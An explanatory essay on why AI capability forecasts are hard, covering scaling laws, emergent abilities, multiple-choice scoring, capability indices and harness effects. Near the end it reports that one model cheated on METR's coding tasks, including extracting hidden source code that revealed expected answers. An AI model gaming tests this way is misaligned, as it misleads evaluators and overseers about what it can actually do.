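Each step of pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on a batch of text. A batch for Pythia is about two million tokens, so each adjustment draws on about two million predictions. Developers choose training settings that make the loss fall steadily. The test text comes from the same mixture as the training text, so a model that improves on one nearly always improves on the other.

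Addition and honesty don't have these advantages. Pretraining improves them only as far as they help to predict text, so they can improve, stall or get worse while the loss falls. Models with the same loss can also differ in other ways. Even the loss is less informative when the test text comes from a different source than the training text, as when Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested English-trained models on code.

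Training directly for a quantity doesn't guarantee that its curve will be predictable, though. Reinforcement learning trains for reward, but some of the recipes Khatri and colleagues tried broke down partway through training.

### Where the power law comes from

In the quantization model, the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the text. This idea is popular because language has many power laws. The best known is Zipf's law for word frequencies, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives as an example.

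The quantization model doesn't quite match the measured exponents. It predicts that if the exponent for model size is α, the exponent for training steps is α/(α+1). Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 for size therefore implies 0.25 for training, but the measured exponent for training tokens was 0.28. The gap is larger with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the recovered data, which give a predicted exponent of 0.26 and a measured one of 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the model is accurate for size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

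Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, also start from the text, but they measure its properties directly. They measure how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more certain as the model sees more of the preceding text. From these measurements they calculate how quickly the loss should fall with more data, without adjusting any constants. The predicted rate matched that of models they trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. These datasets are small compared with the ones developers use, and the theory covers only the effect of data.

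Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, argues that the exponents come mostly from how language models are built. Liu's formula has three terms and a floor:

L = c₁/m + c₂/ℓ + c₃/τ^(1/3) + L₀

- m is the width, the number of values the model uses to represent each token. Models need to represent far more features than this, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. The interference shrinks as 1/m.
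- ℓ is the number of layers. Liu finds that the layers mostly do similar work and reduce errors by averaging, which gives 1/ℓ.
- τ is training time. Usually only a few tokens could plausibly come next, and as the model gets close to the right probabilities, the corrections it receives get smaller. Learning slows down as a power law.

A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so the first two terms shrink as 1/N^(1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to Hoffmann's 0.34.

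Liu fitted a version of this formula to about 200 of the data points that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, with an average error of 0.4%. Because the losses were already known, this error isn't comparable with the 4% errors of real forecasts. The fitted exponent for data was 0.30 ± 0.01, slightly below a third. Liu attributes the difference to the amount of data being only an approximate measure of training time. The exponents were closer to a third for Pythia models, whose training time is known.

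If Liu is right, changing the text should change the constants in a scaling law but not the exponents. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with this. Across their datasets, κ, the ratio of two datasets' exponents, stayed near 1, while the constant K varied threefold. But the datasets might have had similar statistics, in which case Cagnetta's theory would also predict similar exponents.

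Both sides could be right about different stages of training. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), language statistics predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches early training, while Liu's one-third law applies later. A curve fitted to the early part of a run would then extrapolate poorly, which may be one reason Choshen and colleagues got better forecasts by discarding the start of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a "local empirical model", since different ranges can have different slopes.

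### What the average hides

If a model develops a behavior that changes its loss by 2 nats on one token in 100,000, its average loss changes by 2/100,000, or 0.00002 nats. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and a difference of 2 nats changes a token's probability by a factor of about 7.

That is far too small to see. For a model with Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.92, a 4% forecasting error is 0.077, nearly 4,000 times larger. Liu's 0.4% error is nearly 400 times larger. With the earlier standard deviation of 3, reducing the sampling error to 0.00002 would take over 20 billion test tokens, though comparing two models on the same text would take fewer.

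Users could easily notice a habit that appears once in every 100,000 tokens. If a reply is 500 tokens long, the habit appears in about one reply in 200, so a chatbot that writes a million replies a day would show it about 5,000 times.

Some tokens also contribute much more to the average than others. Michaud and colleagues found that penalties close to zero are by far the most common for Pythia models but add very little to the loss. Most of the loss comes from tokens that are hard to guess, to which the model gave a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

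In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues tested whether average loss throws away useful information. They trained a small neural network to use data from the first fifth of a training run to forecast the model's accuracy on 66 tasks during the rest of the run. The network was given the probabilities for 256,000 tokens, and its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. A standard formula that converts average loss into accuracy was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

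The network also received the model's earlier scores, which the formula didn't, so a better comparison is between versions of the same network. The version given separate token losses beat the version given only average losses on all ten individually listed benchmarks. On eight of the ten, the version given averages did worse than a version given no losses.

### Averages that are hard to forecast

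A share index is an average of hundreds of prices, but nobody can reliably forecast how it will change tomorrow. Suppose an index covers 500 shares with equal weights, and each share's daily change has a standard deviation of 2%. If the shares moved independently, the index would have a standard deviation of about 0.09%. But shares tend to move together. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.3, the standard deviation of the index is about 1.1%, and adding more shares hardly reduces it. Investors also act on forecasts. If they could tell that the index would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and the rise would happen today.

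Averaging removes the movements particular to each part but leaves those that all the parts share, and the loss has shared movements too. Van der Wal and colleagues studied 50 training runs, and two of them, both of 410-million-parameter models, had sudden spikes in the loss and unusual test scores. Corrections to Pythia's training code also shifted a whole model's loss at once. Hu and colleagues found that formulas based on average loss made errors about four times larger on model families with different training text and designs than on new random seeds of models used to fit the formulas.

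Scaling laws avoid most of this because developers hold the design, text and training method fixed and can train as many small models as they can afford.

Rates of behavior are also averages. If each chatbot reply with an invented citation counts as 1 and every other reply counts as 0, the average is the share of replies with an invented citation. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 10,000 replies will measure it to within about 0.2 percentage points. The rate may also change smoothly with model size, as Ganguli and colleagues found for toxicity. Researchers have begun to forecast such rates before release.

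But pretraining doesn't push down the rate of invented citations, and the replies don't come from a fixed collection of text. A change in the standing instructions can affect every reply at once, just as bad news can affect every share. The Code World Model's testers raised its honesty score by making such a change. Forecasters also have much less data, since a developer releases only a few chatbots, usually with different post-training each time.

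## Why test scores do not simply follow the loss

A model answers test questions with the same next-token probabilities that determine its loss, so researchers can try to forecast a test score by forecasting the loss and converting it. This works for some tests but not others. The way a test converts probabilities into a score can hide or distort progress, and a model's loss can fall without the model gaining the knowledge that a particular test requires.

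### Abilities that appear only in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. Scores on a test of such an ability stay at the level of random guessing up to some model size, then rise well above it. Someone with only the smaller models' scores would predict that the next model would fail too.

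One of their cases is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and neither did Chinchilla. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled its PaLM model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, using about ten times as much compute, and the larger version did well above chance without those changes. This is better evidence of unpredictability than a curve examined only afterwards, because experts had seen the flat scores and proposed a change that turned out to be unnecessary.

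The size at which an ability appears also differs between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than random guessing, while Google's LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Forecasters therefore can't assume that an ability will appear at the same size in one family as it did in another.

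Techniques for improving a model's performance can also be emergent. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and it helped only much larger ones. Asking a model to write out its reasoning also helped only large models. A laboratory that had tried either technique only on small models would probably have dropped it. Other researchers soon got fine-tuning on instructions to work in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so the original size threshold partly reflected the methods known at the time.

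### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then

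accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

where the loss is the average penalty on the answer's tokens. For a 30-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss on the answer | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 removes three wrong tokens from the average answer but hardly changes the score. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes 2.7 more, and the score rises by 70 points. Someone who saw only the scores would think that the model had suddenly learned the task.

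Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a 0.80 chance of getting each token right gets about one whole answer in 800 right. On a 100-question test, it would score zero about 88% of the time and appear unable to do the task.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model gets the point if it gives the correct option more probability than any other. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. If many questions are about equally hard, a small improvement in the probabilities can change many answers at once.

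To test their explanation, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took answers from models in the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were four or five digits long. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

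*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* reports that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match with the right answer or highest probability on the right option. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, so a search of it would probably also turn up some jumps by chance.

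Finally, they produced jumps on purpose by changing how they scored small networks that reconstruct images. The networks improved smoothly as they grew, but when the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six of their emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were at chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation of the sudden jumps in score, partly because it didn't let anyone predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

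### Replies to the scoring argument

One reply is that all-or-nothing scoring may be the right kind. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so for somebody who needs the sum, the model did go from useless to useful. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises gradually on a finer one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best measure depends on what people want. They don't claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones look like products of the analysis.

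A stronger reply is that some abilities stay flat and then rise even under smooth measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and compared them by loss instead of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2, then began to climb. The four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems).

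Accuracy on MMLU is an all-or-nothing measure, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the two exams with smooth measures. The average probability of the correct option showed the same bend at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, which here sums the squared errors over all four options and ranges from 0 to 2, already fell before that threshold, which at first seems to support the scoring argument.

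But a Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. Suppose the correct option is equally often A, B, C and D. A model that always puts 100% on A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, averaging 1.5. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The second model has the better (lower) score but knows no more than the first. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing, and their models didn't get below it until the loss passed the threshold. They suspect that the same problem affects the BIG-Bench results that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo re-scored with the Brier score. If those scores were divided by the number of options, as Du and colleagues believe, only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that, besides checking whether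 a measure is smooth, people have to decide which value of it shows that the model has begun to master the task.

In Du's curves, scores rise gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The rise is less abrupt than the word "emergence" suggests, but it is just as hard to predict from models that are all still on the flat part of the curve.

Once researchers have found the threshold for an ability, they can use the scaling law for the loss to predict when larger models in the same family will reach it. Suppose the threshold is 2.2, the loss has a floor of 1.7, and the best model so far has a loss of 2.4. The loss above the floor has to fall from 0.7 to 0.5. With the compute exponent of about 0.155 that follows from Hoffmann's constants, this takes roughly nine times as much compute. Researchers can't make this prediction for an ability that no model has yet shown, because nobody has observed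 its threshold. The 2.2 threshold also can't be applied to other families, because loss values depend on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that larger models won't necessarily reveal new thresholds.

Some abilities may require a model of a certain design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, the stages that process text one after another. The paper presents this as strong evidence against the idea that emergence is a mirage. It shows that a model can truly lack an ability that a slightly deeper one could learn. But anyone who knew how many layers the task needs could easily forecast such a jump, since developers choose the number of layers.

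*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary statistics, changed abruptly at the same time. This is evidence against the view that sharp changes come only from how tests are scored. However, these measures describe the text that small models produce, so the result is only weak evidence about scores on tests of reasoning or knowledge.

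Both sides agree that all-or-nothing scoring creates some jumps and that some scores stay at chance even under smooth measures. They disagree about how many of the published cases are of each kind, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. For a forecaster, the sharpness of a rise matters less than whether anything measurable in small models can be used to predict it. A smooth measure of the right answers often exists, but it may not be enough to predict the score.

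### How a smooth probability becomes an erratic score

A year after the "mirage" paper, its lead researcher and a larger team examined why multiple-choice scores are so hard to predict even when the probabilities behind them are not. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, used five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result tracked the compute used to train it. They did this at each step of the calculation that leads from the model's probabilities to its accuracy:

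1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability. This doesn't change the order of the models, so a correlation of their ranks stays the same.
3. Divide by the total probability that the model gives to all the options listed in the question. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%.
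4. Turn the result into a score. The Brier score made little further difference. Accuracy lowered the correlations again.

Most of the predictability disappears at step 3, where the probabilities of the wrong options enter the calculation. An invented question with four options shows how this happens:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
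| Penalty on the correct option | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

The penalty on the correct option falls by the same amount from each model to the next, so that trend is easy to extend. The answer goes from right to wrong and back because the medium model gives one of the wrong options an even lower penalty. To predict the answer, a forecaster would also need the trend for that option.

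In the real data, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute grew. This makes sense if a larger model first learns what kind of answer a question calls for and only later which answer is right. Du and colleagues cite the same pattern in earlier work by Xia and colleagues, where the model assigned higher probabilities to both right and wrong options as training went on, and these probabilities diverged only near the end. While they rise together, the loss on the right answer improves smoothly but accuracy stays flat.

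But the tendency is too variable to use for forecasting. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that, for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a trend for every wrong option in every question, but leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately.

If some probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy may go up, go down or stay the same, depending on whether either option was competing with the correct answer. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these effects the way it removes noise from the loss.

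This weakens the earlier paper's practical advice to use smooth measures such as the Brier score for forecasting. The Brier score removes some of the jumps, but it also depends on the wrong options, so switching to it doesn't restore predictability. The later study covers only multiple-choice questions, and it measures how well results track compute across existing models instead of forecasting the results of new ones.

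### Scores that fall as models grow

On some tests, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, and its designers chose them to be hard for GPT-3 in particular. Wei and colleagues note that larger versions of GPT-3 were more likely to repeat these misconceptions.

A model with a lower loss can score worse on a test because it has learned false claims that are common in its training text. For example, many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that predicts text better will also be better at predicting this claim, so it may score worse on a question about it than a tiny model that never learned the claim and guesses. Both the lower loss and the lower score are what we should expect from training a model to predict text.

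In U-shaped scaling, scores fall as models get larger and then recover. On a question about a common misconception, a small model guesses, a medium one has learned the misconception, and a large one has also learned that it is false. The invented question in the table above follows this pattern, and TruthfulQA may too. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, DeepMind's smaller Gopher models did no better than chance, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above chance. GPT-3's decline and Gopher's recovery may be the two sides of a U, but the evidence is only suggestive because they come from different families of models and different versions of the test.

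Instruction tuning also hurt small models but helped large ones. In a case like this, extending the trend from small models gets both the direction and the size of the effect wrong.

### Forecasting scores from the loss

Despite these problems, the loss often predicts scores well. In Du's experiments, models with the same loss got about the same score, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or larger and trained on less. Scores tracked compute less closely. On the eight benchmarks that improved steadily, the correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99. On the four with a threshold, it was between −0.83 and −0.90.

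These figures describe models that the researchers had already tested, so they aren't forecasts. Those models also shared a training text, a way of splitting it into tokens and a design. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's LLaMA models and in Pythia, except early in the training of the largest LLaMA. But Tay and colleagues, whom they cite, found that models of different designs with the same pretraining loss could perform differently after fine-tuning. This is a serious limit because developers fine-tune nearly every model they release.

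Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, made actual forecasts. They trained 104 models and fitted two formulas, one that gives the loss from the compute and the number of tokens per parameter, and one that gives the error rate from the loss:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

When the loss is high, the second term is close to zero and the error rate is close to ε, the error rate of a model that has learned nothing useful. The constants k and γ set how quickly the error rate falls as the loss falls. With invented values of ε = 0.75, k = 3 and γ = 1.5, losses of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 give error rates of 68%, 60% and 43%. The second half-point drop in loss reduces the error rate by about twice as much as the first.

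The researchers chained the two formulas to predict the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. They report that the predicted average error rate over 17 tasks was accurate, but predictions for single tasks were much noisier. The method worked for models trained on each of three collections of web text. A developer could use it to estimate how good a planned model will be in general, but not whether it will pass a particular test.

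Replacing the general loss with the loss on the task itself may improve predictions. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues do this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), using a model ladder, which is a series of small models of increasing size. As Lourie, Hu and Cho describe the approach in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), it first predicts the task loss from compute, then the score from the task loss. This should help when the loss on a task falls at a different rate from the loss on text as a whole. But if the task loss measures only the probability of the correct answer, it still leaves out the probabilities of the wrong options, which also affect the score.

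Hu and colleagues trained a forecasting network that uses the losses on many separate tokens, and its forecasts were more accurate than those based on average losses. But it forecasts the rest of a training run already under way, which is easier than forecasting a new, larger model from smaller ones.

### Why researchers disagree about how predictable scores are

Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss on each of 46 tasks, using models that Gadre and colleagues had trained. They judged that accuracy improved smoothly enough to be predictable on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, varied widely around a rising trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose abruptly.

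The 39% figure is compatible with Gadre's finding that average error is predictable, because averaging over 17 tasks hides much of the variation in each one. If the forecast for each task is typically off by 5 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average will typically be off by 5/√17, or about 1.2 points. Gadre's average also covers fewer than half of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues sorted.

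The share of tasks that improve steadily with the loss also depends on which tasks are chosen. Eight of Du's 12 benchmarks did so. Du's tasks were mostly well-known benchmarks, while several of Gadre's came from BIG-Bench, which includes many tasks that were too hard for the models of the time.

Lourie and colleagues judged by eye which tasks were predictable, using informal descriptions because they thought researchers would disagree about any formal rule too. Their "predictable" category excludes tasks on which scores fall steadily as models improve, although a forecaster who had noticed the decline could extend it. It also excludes tasks with a rising but noisy trend, which might still allow a rough forecast. The share of tasks on which a forecast would come close could therefore be higher or lower than 39%.

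Their results on changes in the experimental setup are more worrying for forecasters. They compared Gadre's models with a set trained by Magnusson and colleagues, on tasks that both groups had used. Both sets included models trained on C4, a collection of web text. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre's models but rose steadily in Magnusson's. The two groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options.

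Some of the differences came from the experiments, not the tasks. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's models because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer in Gadre's models, whose losses covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues left out another benchmark, SIQA, because at least some of the Gadre group's experiments used testing software whose version of SIQA had wrong answers marked as correct.

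The text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, both groups had the same relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a story. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better for a given loss, probably because they were bad at predicting code, which has little to do with HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when the loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on code.

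A developer can reduce these problems by keeping the training text, the model design, the prompts and the test fixed, checking each task's curve separately, and relying more on averages than on single scores. Even then, a scaling law may not be the best tool for a particular decision. Lourie and colleagues cite Magnusson's finding that developers choosing a mix of training text do as well or better by comparing small models, without extrapolating to large ones.

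## Uneven abilities and what a capability score leaves out

A model with a high average score can still fail at tasks most people find easy. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that the model's strengths and weaknesses don't match what people find easy or hard.

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, a randomized trial with 758 consultants at BCG, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it. The tasks had seemed about equally difficult, so the consultants had little warning of which kind they were facing.

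GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a more recent example. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 2D puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve every game, but the score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Even so, 7.8% is surprisingly low for a model that can do research mathematics. OpenAI traced much of the weakness to the software that ran the test.

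### Why one number can summarize most scores

Models have jagged profiles, but those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so each ability may not need its own forecast. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks of different categories, so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding fairly well.

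With a typical rank correlation of 0.73, ranks on one benchmark account for about half of the variation in ranks on another (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Some of that agreement reflects differences in release date. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks with scores from many years correlate more highly. Models released in the same month may rank less consistently across benchmarks than these figures suggest.

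Epoch AI uses the agreement to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which has the same form as the formula from educational testing, with a whole benchmark in place of a single task:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise once capability approaches difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep curve. With invented benchmarks, a five-point gain in capability looks like this:

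| Benchmark | D | α | Score if C = 150 | Score if C = 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 130 | 0.20 | 98% | 99% |
| Medium, steep | 150 | 0.20 | 50% | 73% |
| Medium, shallow | 150 | 0.05 | 50% | 56% |
| Very hard | 180 | 0.20 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Epoch AI estimates C for every model and D and α for every benchmark together. Few models have taken every test, but overlaps connect them. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and a later model took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 put both models and all three tests on the same scale. By June 2026, Epoch was combining 41 benchmarks. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and it requires at least four benchmark scores to rate a model. Because Epoch fits all the values together, a new result can slightly change an old model's index.

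Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match between models' actual benchmark scores and those implied by its index. The index was built from those same scores, though, so matching them is easier than predicting new ones. A somewhat harder check used METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. Capability estimates based on a single benchmark typically explained 62% of the variation in time horizons, less than an estimate that combined benchmarks.

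The differences between models that the common factor doesn't explain follow patterns. The largest is the "Claudiness" in Epoch's title, which is roughly a tendency to do better at coding than a model's general level would suggest and worse at other things. Epoch therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

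Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one common factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and one by Ilić that found a single factor. The answer depends partly on which tests and models a study includes. Small gaps in any overall score may also be due to measurement noise. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that such scores contain a substantial amount of it.

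### What this means for forecasting

A forecaster should be able to predict the index better than any single score. Predicting a score also requires knowing the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and the model's particular strengths can still shift the result. An error of five points in the index is modest, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But on the steep benchmark in the table, with an underestimate of that size, a model forecast to score 50% would score 73%.

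Researchers also have to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope from the scores of models already tested on it. If all of those models scored close to zero, the benchmark poses the same problem as the threshold abilities that Du and colleagues studied.

The index is easier to forecast partly because it leaves so much out. Epoch AI describes the absolute values as meaningless by themselves, and nobody can tell from a forecast of 170 whether a model will be able to file a tax return. A highly specialized model may get a low index despite being very good in its field. Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train with particular tests in mind, and Epoch cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. That would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

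### How the setup changes the score

Testing a model on a game requires a program, called a harness, that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize, the organization that runs ARC-AGI-3, uses a deliberately plain harness so that it can compare models from different companies. In that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again each time. When the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

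OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

The difference was even larger for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on a set of unpublished games, using both the standard harness and one with the developer's memory features. The tests also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model computes before it answers.

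| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the developer's memory features, turning off extra reasoning lowered Astra's score by about three points. In the standard harness, scores varied by 45 points, and Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning than with a little. The best run with the memory features cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

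ARC Prize now publishes both results because the standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the other is closer to how customers use the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in the site's own coverage, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. A developer who had treated the puzzle games as a lasting weakness of language models would have been wrong within months. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people, but with the memory features, Astra needed fewer than the median human on 96% of levels.

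Scores also depend on what the testers count as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR calculates this from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

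| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's capability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The model's disposition to cheat thus changed the estimate of its capability by a factor of more than 20. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. The common factor makes this kind of inference reasonable.

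A forecast of a score therefore has to state the harness, the set of questions, the reasoning effort, the spending limit and the rule for cheating. Astra scores above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness but not with the other, so a forecast that gave this result a 90% chance would get a Brier score of 0.01 with the first and 0.81 with the second. Anybody who predicts what users will get from a model next year also has to predict next year's harnesses, because engineers keep finding better ways to run models.

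### From test scores to use

Luca Righetti wrote for METR that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. He and others then tested whether models could help beginners do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that represent steps in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

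Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) had predicted 27% with models and 12% without, so they were far too optimistic about beginners in both groups.

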